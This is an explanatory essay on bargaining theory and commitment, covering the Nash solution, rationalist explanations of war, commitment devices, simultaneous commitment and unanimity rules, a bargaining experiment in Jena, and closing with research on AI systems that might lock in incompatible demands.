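# Binding commitments, flexible preferences and bargaining between agents with conflicting utility functions

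## When conflicting utility functions prevent a deal

In bargaining, agents that want different things try to agree on an outcome. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Game theorists describe what an agent wants with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome and to each gamble over outcomes. The agent acts to get the highest number it can. Two utility functions conflict when they rank different outcomes highest, as they do in almost every negotiation. Agents can still reach a deal when their utility functions conflict. For example, a seller wants a high price and a buyer wants a low one, but they can trade if there is a price that both prefer to no sale.

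Negotiations sometimes break down, and the strikes, lawsuits and wars that follow cause large losses that a settlement would have avoided. Whether the parties settle, and on what terms, depends partly on whether they can bind themselves to a demand or a promise, and on whether their preferences can change before or during the talks.

### A hundred hours of machine time

Suppose agents A and B share a computer and have 100 hours of machine time to divide. Each agent's utility is the number of hours it receives. If they fail to agree, each gets 20 hours, its *no-deal outcome*, and the other 60 go to waste. Those 60 hours are the *surplus*, the total that a deal can add to the agents' no-deal outcomes.

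Each agent gains from any deal that gives it more than 20 of the 100 hours. The *bargaining range*, the set of deals that both agents prefer to no deal, therefore runs from 20 to 80 hours for A. An outcome is *efficient* if no change could help one agent without hurting the other. Every division that uses all 100 hours is efficient, even 79 to 21, but 45 hours each with 10 left idle is not. An *impasse* is a failure to agree even though the bargaining range is not empty.

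Efficiency alone does not determine where in the range the agents should settle. In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the no-deal outcome. If A gets x hours of the 100, A's gain is x − 20 and B's gain is 80 − x. The product (x − 20)(80 − x) is zero at both ends of the range, 500 when A gets 70 hours and 800 when A gets 60. It is highest, at 900, when each agent gets 50 hours, so that split is the *Nash bargaining solution*.

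Nash showed that maximizing the product of the agents' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions: the result is efficient, agents in identical positions get the same, the units of utility make no difference, and removing deals the rule would not have chosen does not change its choice. The condition about units matters because utility has no natural scale. Measuring B's machine time in minutes instead of hours multiplies every product by 60, so the same deal still has the largest product.

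The no-deal outcome matters much more. If A could count on 40 hours without an agreement, the product would become (x − 40)(80 − x), which peaks at 60. A gets ten extra hours because its fallback is better, though neither agent has changed what it wants. The Nash solution describes a reasonable settlement but does not explain how the agents reach it or why they might fail to.

A and B have exactly opposed preferences over how to divide the full 100 hours, since every hour for one is an hour less for the other. They still have reason to agree, because a deal gives them 60 more hours in total than no deal.

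### Preferences that leave less room, or none

Now suppose that B has no use for the machine and wants only for A to get as little time on it as possible. B's utility is then the negative of A's. The no-deal outcome leaves A with 20 hours, and any deal that A prefers to it is worse for B. The bargaining range is therefore empty, and no procedure or promise can produce a deal that helps both agents. Game theorists call this a zero-sum conflict. Such conflicts are rarer than everyday talk of opposed interests suggests, because an agent in B's position must be willing to give up all its own hours to deny A a single one.

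The range can also be empty because of one agent's view of compromise. A may regard the whole machine as its own and prefer 20 hours with no agreement to any agreement that gives B a share. A will then accept nothing short of all 100 hours, and B, which gets 20 without a deal, will refuse. Sixty hours go unused, but this is not an impasse in the sense defined above, because A prefers no deal to anything B could accept. Such a ranking is extreme, since A must prefer 20 hours without an agreement to 99 hours with one, whatever else B might add.

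A less extreme case is harder to classify. Suppose each agent has a single job that takes 60 hours, and its utility is 1 if the job gets finished and 0 otherwise. Neither agent can finish its job if they get 20 hours each, or even 50 each. No division serves both agents, and a 60-40 split finishes one job but leaves the other agent with a utility of 0.

A coin toss makes a deal possible if the winner takes 60 hours. Each agent then has an even chance of finishing, which is worth 0.5 to it, against 0 with no deal. Because a utility function ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes, the toss counts as a possible deal, and the bargaining range is not empty. Once the coin has landed, however, the loser would rather toss again, which would be worth 0.5 to it. It is no worse off if it walks out, since 20 idle hours are worth as much to it as 40. The deal therefore needs a *binding commitment*,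 one that the agent cannot revoke once it is made. Under the original preferences, an agent has a reason to stay in an equal division because walking out would reduce its share from 50 hours to 20.

### Why bargaining fails when a deal exists

The best-known analysis of missed deals, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why states with rational leaders ever fight when both lose something by fighting. It illustrates the puzzle with two players who must split $100. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. In general, if A wins a war with probability p and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width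 of that range is c_A + c_B, the total that fighting would waste.

Saying that each side expected to gain from war therefore explains very little unless we also know what kept them from a settlement both preferred. Fearon found three answers consistent with rational leaders: private information that the parties have reason to misrepresent, promises that nobody can enforce, and goods that they cannot divide.

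Private information can prevent a deal even when there is one that both agents would accept. Suppose A makes B a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether B has access to a second machine. If there is no deal, B gets 40 hours with the second machine and the usual 20 without it. If A demands 60 hours, B accepts in either case (assuming that it accepts when indifferent). If A demands 80, B accepts only if it has no second machine, and otherwise A is left with its own 20. If A puts the chance of a second machine at one in four, demanding 80 is worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 hours on average, which is more than the certain 60. A rational A therefore demands 80 and runs a one-in-four risk of no deal.

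If B tells A about the second machine, A learns nothing, because a B without one would gain by saying the same thing. For this reason, Fearon argued that ignorance alone does not sufficiently explain war, and attributed war to whatever prevents the parties from sharing what they know. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight; their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its resolve believable by mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation, which a less determined state would hesitate to do, but these steps can themselves raise the risk of war.

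Sometimes a party could prove its strength, but the proof would help its opponent. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan was better informed because it had better intelligence and a clearer view of its own reformed army. Fearon notes that states rarely publish their war plans, because an enemy who has read them is harder to beat.

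Two sides that know everything about each other may still fail to reach a deal if nobody can enforce it and one of them would later gain by breaking it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out when this happens. The same mechanism applies to the machine if A and B now bargain over two weeks, with 100 hours in each. Suppose B can break off talks at the start and lock in 120 of the 200 hours, leaving A with 40 and wasting the other 40. Suppose also that A's position is about to improve, so in the second week A could secure 90 hours without B's consent.

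A must offer B at least 120 hours to keep it bargaining. A can give B all 100 hours of the first week, but can credibly promise only 10 of the second, because B knows that A will then be able to take 90 and won't settle for less. The total is 110, so B breaks off. Both would have preferred a contract giving B 130 hours and A 70, but no court could hold A to it. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining must fail when the shift in power from one period to the next (here 90 − 40 = 50) exceeds the surplus (here 200 − 120 − 40 = 40). When power shifts slowly, each side can offer the other enough in each period to keep it bargaining, and the lack of enforcement does less harm.

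**Indivisible goods.** A compromise may be unavailable when the parties cannot divide what they want, as when only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne. Fearon accepted this logic but doubted that it explains many wars, because states can usually pay each other, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. He mentioned Mafia families that shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid fighting over them. Where states do treat something as indivisible, he suspected that domestic politics and convention were the cause.

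Powell went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate explanation. Suppose a fight would give A the prize with probability p and destroy a fraction d of its value. The fight is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery with the same odds and no destruction is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is more for both. But the parties have no way to make the loser accept the result. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which arbitration would save both firms money but is useless if the loser can still go to court. He therefore counts two explanations, information and commitment.

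The sixty-hour job supports his view, since the parties could have tossed a coin and the only doubt was whether the loser would accept the result. Fearon's third category still matters in practice, because indivisible goods lead parties to use lotteries instead of shares, and the loser of a lottery may have nothing left to lose by walking out.

Powell gives reasons not to rely too heavily on private information to explain war. Civil wars often continue for years after each side has learned what the other can do. Britain went to war in 1939 as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims, but if uncertainty was the cause, greater certainty should have made war less likely. Private information seems to explain how a conflict starts better than why it continues.

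A missing commitment does not always do damage. In the usual model of a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the proposer must honour an offer once accepted and must fight once refused. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) removes these obligations one at a time. In its model, a proposer that can withdraw an accepted offer still makes the same demand and keeps to it, even though acceptance reveals weakness. In the machine-time example, if B accepts A's demand for 80 hours, A learns that B has no second machine, but A gains nothing by asking for more because 80 hours was already the most that such a B would concede. Letting the proposer make another offer after a refusal does change the bargaining, though the change shrinks as the parties become more patient.

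### Commitment devices

If a lack of commitment can block a deal, it matters how agents become committed. Economists have studied this mostly in people who do not trust themselves. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as an arrangement by which an agent restricts its future choices by making some of them more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". The device must also serve mainly to help the agent carry out its own plans, and it must have no strategic purpose towards others. This excludes the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, because its builders wanted to deter an attack and had no wish to destroy the world. Bargainers need the devices that the second condition excludes, those meant to influence others. Both kinds of device work by making some of the agent's later choices less attractive or impossible.

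Bryan and his co-authors arrange commitment devices on a scale from hard to soft. A hard device carries a real penalty or reward, as when a saver forfeits interest by missing a monthly instalment. Their example of a soft device, which carries only a psychological penalty, is a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". At the hard end, the penalty is so severe that it removes the choice, making the commitment binding.

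*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in the Philippines that used both hard and soft commitment devices. A rural bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account from which they could not withdraw until a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so its only added benefit was the restriction on withdrawals. 202 clients (28.4 percent) opened one. After twelve months, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive the offer than in the control group. The restriction was a hard device, with exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area. Most of the savers also bought a locked box and the bank kept the only key. The box was a soft device because anyone could have broken it open.

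The experiment is good evidence that people will give up flexibility, if not money, to restrict their own choices, and that the restrictions can change what they do. It is weaker evidence about penalties that a person can choose to incur. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, a review of studies on commitment devices found that often more than half of the people who adopted one failed to follow through, and many incurred the penalty. A penalty does not necessarily make a commitment binding, so a bargainer facing a commitment backed by one has to judge whether the penalty is large enough.

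A commitment made to influence another agent has to be *credible*, meaning that the other agent believes it, either because it can check the commitment or because it knows that breaking it would not benefit the agent that made it. Commitment devices for saving don't need this. A locked account, for example, works even if nobody else knows about it.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort commitments by two distinctions. A commitment is unilateral if one agent makes it alone and multilateral if several make it together. It is unconditional if it holds whatever the others do, and conditional if its content depends on what they do or have committed to. With the 100 hours of machine time, the combinations look like this:

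| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | A binds itself to refuse any deal that gives it less than 70 hours. | A binds itself to accept 50 hours if B asks for no more than 50, and to refuse every deal otherwise. |
| **Multilateral** | A and B sign a contract for 50 hours each. | A and B sign a contract for 50 hours each, and an agent that overruns its share forfeits 20 hours to the other. |

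If B believes that A cannot go below 70 hours, B does best to take the remaining 30, since the alternative is 20. A then gets 20 hours more than under the Nash solution, and B gets 20 fewer. If B has also bound itself to demand 70 hours, the two claims total 140 and no deal is possible. The conditional commitment leaves B no worse off than an equal split and gives it a reason not to ask for more than that.

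Commitments can also benefit both sides. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to cross several lanes in heavy traffic. A second driver would make room only if the first commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane. If the first driver cannot make that commitment believable, both miss out on a small gain.

The same authors list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as commitment devices. An agent can stake its reputation, hand the decision to someone who will not give way, sign an enforceable contract, or run on hardware that makes the other choice impossible. For software agents, much of this would have to come from outside the agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) include commitment devices, which would work much like contracts between companies, among the shared systems they propose. They expect these devices to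 be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

### Flexible preferences and mere concessions

A commitment device changes which actions an agent can take, or what it loses by taking them, but not its utility function. Changing the utility function itself can also alter the outcome of bargaining. This can happen in three ways, which differ in who makes the change and when.

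An agent's owner can choose its preferences before bargaining starts. Suppose the owner of A sends a delegate to bargain in A's place, and the delegate prefers no deal to any deal under 60 hours. The bargaining range then shrinks from 20 to 80 hours to 60 to 80 hours. If the two bargainers settle in the middle, as the Nash rule prescribes, the owner gets 70 hours. The delegate has made no binding commitment, but its preferences differ from A's, and B has to take them into account if it can tell what they are.

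Agents can revise their preferences jointly, as part of the deal. The two agents with the sixty-hour jobs could each agree to value the completion of either job, in effect merging their utility functions. The loser of the coin toss would then not want to toss again. Each agent would still need some assurance that the other had really changed its preferences.

Preferences can also adapt during bargaining. A learning agent may at first rank an unequal split below no deal, then rank it higher after a run of failed negotiations. This change results from the agent's experience with the other side; nobody chose it, and no agreement required it.

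Making a concession is different from changing preferences. Suppose that A opens by demanding 70 hours, meets resistance and settles for 50. Its utility function hasn't changed. A still prefers 70 to 50, and it accepts 50 because 50 is better than 20. From the outside, a concession and a change of preferences can look identical, since A ends up with 50 hours in both cases. One way to tell them apart is for B to offer 70 after all. If A has only conceded, it will accept, but if it has come to prefer an equal split, it will turn down the extra 20 hours.

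## Bargainers who bind themselves to a demand

An agent that can still concede gives the other side a reason to wait. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can therefore gain by making itself unable to concede. If A and B are dividing 100 hours of machine time and B knows that A would settle for 21, B can demand the other 79 and hold out. But if A first binds itself to demanding 79, B is left with 21.

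Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, quote Schelling's example of a union that wants a wage of $2 and expects the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, union officials persuade the members that the firm can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less. The employer then sees that the officials have no room to go below $2, even if they still think $1.70 is better than a strike, because the members would stop following them or replace them.

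Such commitments can fail. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) imagine a country that ties its position in climate talks to emissions per head. If new evidence shows that its emissions are much higher than expected, its negotiators have an excuse to reconsider, which Miettinen and Vanberg, following Schelling, call a loophole. A bargainer often cannot tell in advance whether its commitment will have a loophole, and this uncertainty matters most when both sides try to commit.

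### Two commitments at once

When both agents bind themselves to high demands, as in the earlier case of 70 hours each, they rule out every deal. Schelling described this danger in words, and Vincent Crawford built a formal model of it in 1982. In his model, two bargainers announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, they have a deal. Otherwise, each bargainer privately learns its penalty for backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. The penalty is prohibitive with probability q and zero otherwise. A bargainer that makes a high demand is therefore gambling that it will be unable to back down while the other can do so without penalty.

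*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) makes one small change to the model's payoffs. For any q between 0 and 1, the revised model has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing strategy alone) in which the bargainers fail to agree with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

The arithmetic is simplest in a variant where both agents see each other's costs before deciding whether to give way. Assume from here on that an agent accepts a deal that leaves it exactly as well off as no deal, so the highest demand that can succeed is 80 hours. Suppose A and B are about to demand 50 each, and A considers demanding 80 instead. With probability q(1 − q), A is stuck and B is not, and A gains 30 hours. With probability q², both are stuck and A loses 30. In the other cases A can fall back on B's offer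 of 50. On average, A therefore gains by demanding 80 whenever 1 − q is greater than q, that is, whenever a commitment is more likely to fail than to hold. An unequal split is even less stable, because the agent with the smaller share has more to gain from demanding 80 and less to lose.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, making a commitment also has a small cost, which discourages modest commitments more than aggressive ones. To find out what rational bargainers would do, Ellingsen and Miettinen use iterated strict dominance. They remove every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeat this with the strategies that remain.

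In one version of the machine-time example, commitments never fail and making one uses up an hour. If neither agent commits, they split the time equally. If only one commits, the other takes what is left.

- Committing to 50 hours or less is worse than waiting. If B has not committed, A gets 50 by waiting and saves the hour. If B has committed, A can take whatever B leaves, and a commitment of its own would either block that deal or secure nothing extra.
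- Once those modest claims are gone, any two commitments collide. A claim of 60 hours then succeeds only if the other agent waits, and in that case a claim of 80 would have succeeded too. Claiming 80 most of the time, and occasionally waiting, beats a fixed claim of 60 whatever the other agent does.

Each agent is left with two strategies, to claim 80 or to wait. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three outcomes when commitments never fail. In two of them, one side commits and takes the whole surplus. In the third, conflict is very likely. With these numbers, each agent commits with probability 29/30, which makes it indifferent between committing and waiting. Both commit about 93 percent of the time, and each gets only 21 hours on average. A lower cost of committing makes conflict more likely, because each agent commits with probability 1 − c/30 when the cost is c hours.

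If commitments sometimes fail, the outcomes in which one agent waits disappear. Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds with probability q. If B's attempt succeeds, A gets 20 hours whether or not it has tried to commit. If B's attempt fails, A gets 50 by waiting, but has a chance q of getting 80 by trying. Even when B also tries, trying gains A an average of 30q(1 − q) hours over waiting, so A does better to try if the attempt itself uses up less than that. Both agents then try, and both commitments hold with probability q². Ellingsen and Miettinen show that this is the only outcome that remains.

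With q = 0.5, four cases are equally likely:

| Commitments that hold | Probability | A's hours | B's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 20 | 20 |
| A's only | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| B's only | 25% | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 25% | 50 | 50 |

If both agents try to bind themselves to a demand, each averages 42.5 hours, minus the effort of trying, compared with 50 if neither tries. If only A tried, A would average 65 hours and B 35, so B is right to try as well. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each agent does better by trying, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had tried.

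More reliable commitment devices lower the average outcome when both agents use them. Each agent gets an average of 50 − 30q² hours, before costs, where q is the probability that a commitment holds. If commitments hold nine times out of ten, the chance of an impasse is 81 percent and the average falls to 25.7 hours. Commitment power is valuable to an agent if only that agent has it, or if it can visibly commit before the other does. When both agents have it and commit at the same time, they would be better off with weak devices or none.

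### The price of backing down

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a commitment to 80 hours is as likely to hold as a commitment to 55. The model's results depend heavily on this assumption. But many real commitments hold only because there is a penalty for backing down, and the penalty is usually larger for a larger retreat.

Abhinay Muthoo studied commitments of this kind in papers published in 1992 and 1996. In his 1996 model, each side knows what it would cost the other to withdraw a demand, and the cost rises with the size of the concession. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, note that when the costs are known and each side chooses whether to incur them, the outcome is efficient, and commitment typically affects only how the parties divide the surplus. Neither side risks being unable to back down, because both can work out in advance who would give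 way.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends the idea to bargaining over many rounds. In each round, both sides announce demands at once. If the demands add up to more than the total, each side can stick to its demand or accept the other's offer and take a penalty that grows with the amount it concedes. If both stick, they start a new round, and because they are impatient, a later deal is worth less to them.

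A single round with the machine shows why extreme demands fail. Suppose both agents are about to demand 50 hours, and an agent that backs down loses two more hours for every hour it concedes. A considers demanding 64 instead. If B accepted the remaining 36, it would concede 14 hours and lose another 28, leaving it with 8. B prefers the no-deal outcome of 20, so A's excessive demand has strengthened B's commitment to its own. A can still accept B's offer of 50 and keep 22 after losing 28, so A backs down.

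If A's penalty for backing down is k_A hours per hour conceded and B's is k_B, the deals that survive in one round are those where the ratio of A's gain to B's gain lies between k_A/(1 + k_B) and (1 + k_A)/k_B. With both penalties at two, A can get from 44 to 56 hours. With both at ten, the range narrows to about 48.6 to 51.4. If A's penalty is 20 and B's is ten, A gets between about 59 and 61 hours. The agent that would lose more by backing down gets the larger share, as Schelling's argument implies, but the other agent still gets a good part of the surplus.

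Dutta finds that bargainers agree at once if they can renegotiate any plan that would hurt them both. As their costs of conceding become very high, they settle on a single division, which gives them gains in a fixed proportion that depends on those costs and their patience. Economists call this the Kalai solution, after Ehud Kalai, who proposed it in 1977. If the bargainers cannot renegotiate, the model also has equilibria in which they begin with incompatible demands and soften them over several rounds, though there is a limit to how long this can last.

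Dutta's 2011 paper covers the case between a known cost and a pure gamble. The bargainers make their demands without knowing what a retreat would cost, and both find out before deciding whether to give way. His example is the dispute in India between the government and the activist Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew in advance which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare would lose far more credibility by retreating than the government would, and the government backed down.

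In Dutta's model, disagreement depends on whether the cost of retreating from a demand can take intermediate values. If retreating costs either nothing or more than the whole prize, disagreement can always occur, even when both sides face the same cost. If the cost can take any value in between, and each side observes it with a slight error, two bargainers who face the same cost always agree. The one with the lower demand gets what it demanded unless the cost is high enough to keep both from retreating, so each wants to be the more moderate. When the two costs are independent, disagreement is possible only if low costs are more likely than under a uniform distribution.

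Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction of frequent conflict is therefore most convincing for commitment devices that hold or fail regardless of the demand, such as instructions that a negotiator has no authority to change. It is less convincing for a politician's public promise, because voters will probably forgive a small retreat more easily than a large one.

### Unanimity and majority rule

When more than two parties bargain, the damage that commitments do depends on how many must consent. The European Commission complained in January 2019 that the unanimity rule had blocked some key proposals for years. Miettinen and Vanberg examine whether commitment could be the cause. In their model, each party first tries to commit to a minimum share, and each attempt succeeds with probability ρ. A randomly chosen party, which is not bound by its own commitment, then proposes a division, and the others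 vote. If the proposal fails, a new round begins with new commitments.

Suppose three parties must agree unanimously on how to divide 100 hours, get nothing until they do, and value a deal in the next round at nine tenths of the same deal now. If they expect to agree at once, each expects a third of the total on average, so waiting for the next round is worth 30 hours. The proposer will then accept 30 hours, and the two responders can safely commit to demanding 35 each. These shares add up to 100, so the parties agree even if both commitments hold.

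This arrangement gives each responder a reason to commit to 40 hours instead of 35. If the other responder's commitment fails, the proposer can secure that vote for 30 hours, and the five hours saved go to the responder that demanded 40 instead of to the proposer. If the other commitment holds, the higher demand blocks the deal, and the responder is left with the prospect of the next round, worth 30 hours, instead of 35. The possible gain and loss are both five hours, so the higher demand is better on average if commitments fail more often than they hold. An efficient equilibrium therefore exists for three parties only if ρ is at least one half.

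The condition is harder to meet with more parties, because each additional commitment might fail and leave something to claim. With n parties, ρ must be at least (1/2)^(1/(n − 2)), which is about 92 percent for ten parties and about 97 percent for the 27 members of the European Union.

Unanimity also always allows an equilibrium in which everyone commits aggressively and the parties agree only in a round when at most one responder's commitment holds. With three parties and ρ at 50 percent, each tries to commit to about 42 hours, and the chance of agreement in any given round is 75 percent. Because they can try again, they lose only about 3 percent of the total value. If ρ is 90 percent, the chance of agreement in a round falls to 19 percent and the loss rises to about 30 percent. The efficient equilibrium also exists in that case, and the model does not determine which of the two the parties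 will play.

If two votes out of three are enough, the incentive to commit disappears. The proposer needs only one other vote and seeks it from the responder who demands less. A responder that has committed to a high share gets nothing, so the responders undercut each other until neither demands more than 30 hours, the value of waiting. The same competition arises in larger groups whenever a proposal can pass without every member's consent. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025), the published version of the study, therefore singles out unanimity as the inefficient rule.

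Majority rule is efficient, but it can harm whoever is left out. In the three-party example, the proposer keeps 70 hours, gives 30 to a second party for its vote, and leaves the third with nothing. Unanimity prevents this, since every member can veto a deal that would make it worse off. Miettinen and Vanberg deliberately leave such harms aside, so their result covers the delay unanimity causes but not the harm it prevents.

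### An experiment with twelve euros

All these models assume that bargainers care only about their own share. Chlaß and Miettinen tested how people use commitments by having pairs of students bargain over 12 euros in a laboratory in Jena, Germany. If they failed to agree, player A got 2 euros and player B got nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was 10 euros.

In the first treatment, the pairs played the *ultimatum game*, a standard experiment in which one player makes a single offer and the other accepts or refuses it. A proposed a division while B, without seeing it, chose the smallest amount it would accept. A self-interested B would accept any positive amount, and also zero if it accepts when indifferent, so A should keep all 12 euros.

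In the unilateral treatment, A saw B's minimum before making the proposal, and B could no longer go below it. B should now claim 10 euros, leaving A with 2 euros, the same as A would get from an impasse. Miettinen and Perea had derived this reversal in a model where commitments are also visible but last for only one round, and the advantage passes from the player who makes the offer to the player who answers it.

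In the simultaneous treatment, both players committed at the same time, saw each other's commitments and then played the ultimatum game within those limits. Any two commitments that add up to exactly 12 euros form an equilibrium, provided A claims at least 2. But A has no reason to commit, since A proposes afterwards and can adjust the proposal to B's claim. If A is even slightly unsure what B will do, waiting is better. Chlaß and Miettinen therefore predicted that A would not commit and that B would again claim 10.

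The 288 participants were divided equally among three treatments, each with three sessions of 32 people. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and met each player in the other role once, so they could learn without building a reputation with any one partner. Commitments were free to make and could not fail.

| Treatment | Predicted payoffs (A, B) | Behaviour of experienced players | Chance of agreement in the last round, compared with the ultimatum game |
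|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 12, 0 | About 80% of proposals kept more than 6 euros for A | – |
| Unilateral | 2, 10 | About 80% of B's commitments were 5 or 6 euros | 21 percentage points higher |
| Simultaneous | 2, 10 | Almost all commitments, by A and by B, were 5 or 6 euros | 26 percentage points higher |

No B player committed to the predicted 10 euros in either commitment treatment. The most common commitment was 6 euros, half of the total. In the unilateral treatment, about a fifth of commitments were higher, and some A players learned to give in to them. In the simultaneous treatment, A players committed when in theory they should have waited, and by the last round their commitments were statistically indistinguishable from those of B players.

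Commitment also made agreement more likely. In the late rounds, efficiency came close to 100 percent in both commitment treatments, while players in the ultimatum game kept rejecting offers and did not agree more often with experience. B's estimated payoff in the last round was 3.6 euros in the ultimatum game and about 6 in the commitment treatments, while A's was close to 6 in all three. B's gain therefore came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed, and it hardly reduced A's payoff.

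When only B could commit, A's and B's payoffs over all rounds were essentially the same in Chlaß and Miettinen's own test (p = 0.507), although they write in their conclusion that B earned more. In the simultaneous treatment, A earned about 0.35 euros more than B.

The late-round comparisons need some caution because each treatment had only three sessions, and one unusual player could influence a whole session, since everyone played against everyone in the other role. The first round does not have this problem, because nobody had yet learned from anyone else. In that round, B's commitments were already well above the minimum amounts that B players chose in the ultimatum game (p < 0.001), so the basic difference does not depend on the later rounds.

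In another experiment, by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024), responders chose how much backing down would cost them. Chlaß and Miettinen report that proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the commitment credible. Responders did not adjust their commitments when they knew what the proposer had committed to. In Jena, by contrast, B players claimed slightly less, an estimated 0.34 euros, when A could also commit.

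### Why people claimed about half

Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations. The simplest, that people dislike unequal outcomes, would explain why nobody claimed 10 euros. But they think it doesn't explain why A players demanded so much more in the ultimatum game than B players did in the unilateral treatment, where B had the same strategic advantage.

That contrast is weaker when shares are measured as gains over an impasse, in which A gets 2 euros and B gets nothing. Chlaß and Miettinen framed their own prediction in terms of these gains. On average, A players in the ultimatum game offered about 40 percent of the 12 euros and kept about 7.20, a gain of 5.20. A B player who successfully committed to 6 euros gained 6. By this measure, B players with a commitment were at least as demanding as A players without one, though both claimed far less than the whole surplus of 10 euros.

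Mistakes can also explain B's restraint in the unilateral treatment. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, people usually choose the better action but sometimes err, and they err more often when an error costs little. An A who would get 2 euros from an impasse loses only 0.50 euros by rejecting a deal worth 2.50, so a B who claims nearly everything runs a serious risk of rejection. The explanation fails in the simultaneous treatment, where it predicts lower commitments from A than from B because A can do better by waiting, but both chose an equal split.

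Chlaß and Miettinen find reciprocity more convincing. In their model, a player also cares about the other's payoff, and whether it wishes the other well or ill depends on the options the other has left open. If B's commitment makes it impossible for A to get 6 euros, A becomes spiteful and counts each euro B receives as a loss of θ euros, where θ is between 0 and 1. If B commits to demanding c euros, with c above 6, accepting is worth (12 − c) − θc to A and an impasse is worth 2. A therefore prefers the impasse when c is greater than 10/(1 + θ). With θ = 2/3, that threshold is 6 euros, so B does best to commit to half of the 12 euros.

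The same value of θ gives a different result in the ultimatum game. B accepts any offer of at least 10θ/(1 + θ), which is 4 euros. A can keep 8 because B has no 2 euros to fall back on and punishing A costs B more. The model roughly reproduces what happened in both treatments, although Chlaß and Miettinen chose θ to match the data. In both cases, it predicts that the player with the advantage gains 6 euros and the other gains 4.

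Their last explanation is that people care about how many real choices each player has. In the ultimatum game, A can choose among a dozen meaningful proposals, while B can only accept or reject. A commitment by B narrows this difference, so B may need less compensation for its weaker position. To test this, Chlaß and Miettinen gave participants a questionnaire on moral judgement after the game. In the ultimatum game, B players who reasoned more in terms of equal rights set higher minimum amounts. In the unilateral treatment, A players who reasoned this way demanded less for themselves.

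This evidence is suggestive at best. In the ultimatum game, A players who scored high on equal rights at first demanded more for themselves, the opposite of what the theory implies, and the effect reversed only in the final round. The analysis also tests many kinds of moral reasoning at once, so some associations could be due to chance.

Part of the rise in agreement could come from A knowing B's minimum. In the ultimatum game, A has to guess the smallest offer that B will accept, and some guesses are too low. In the commitment treatments, A sees the number. People differ in how much unfairness they will tolerate, and a visible commitment reveals this private information, which is of the kind that Fearon thought could prevent a deal. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of being bound, because B's minimum became visible and binding at the same time. A treatment in which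 A saw a minimum that B could still lower would help to separate them.

Agents without human concerns for fairness would probably use the same commitments differently. If both players cared only about money, B would claim 10 euros in the unilateral treatment and A would accept. They would agree every time, but they would also do so in the ultimatum game, where A would take everything, so commitment would shift the surplus from A to B without adding to it. The extra agreements in Jena arose because people reject offers that such agents would accept. The experiment is therefore no evidence that commitment makes purely self-interested agents more likely to reach a deal.

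The B players may also have made equal commitments without caring about fairness, since a B player interested only in money would claim about half if enough A players were willing to punish a higher claim. A purely self-interested agent might therefore behave much like the students when it bargains with people, but claim far more from another agent like itself.

When both sides commit at once, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to claim. The equal split was the obvious choice for the students, and with practice almost all of them settled on it. Self-interested agents could also settle on 6 euros each if both expected it, but they could equally settle on 9 and 3, and they would make incompatible demands if their expectations differed. The experiment also removed the main sources of conflict in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, since commitments in the experiment cost nothing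 and never failed, and A could always wait and make the final proposal. It does not show how often people or other agents would reach an impasse if both had reason to gamble on the other's commitment failing.

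## AI systems that race to commit first

In Jena, player A could always wait, see B's commitment and respond to it. AI systems may have to choose before they can do this. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. It describes two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, for example by deploying a subagent bound to instructions that the other side can audit. Because verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same.

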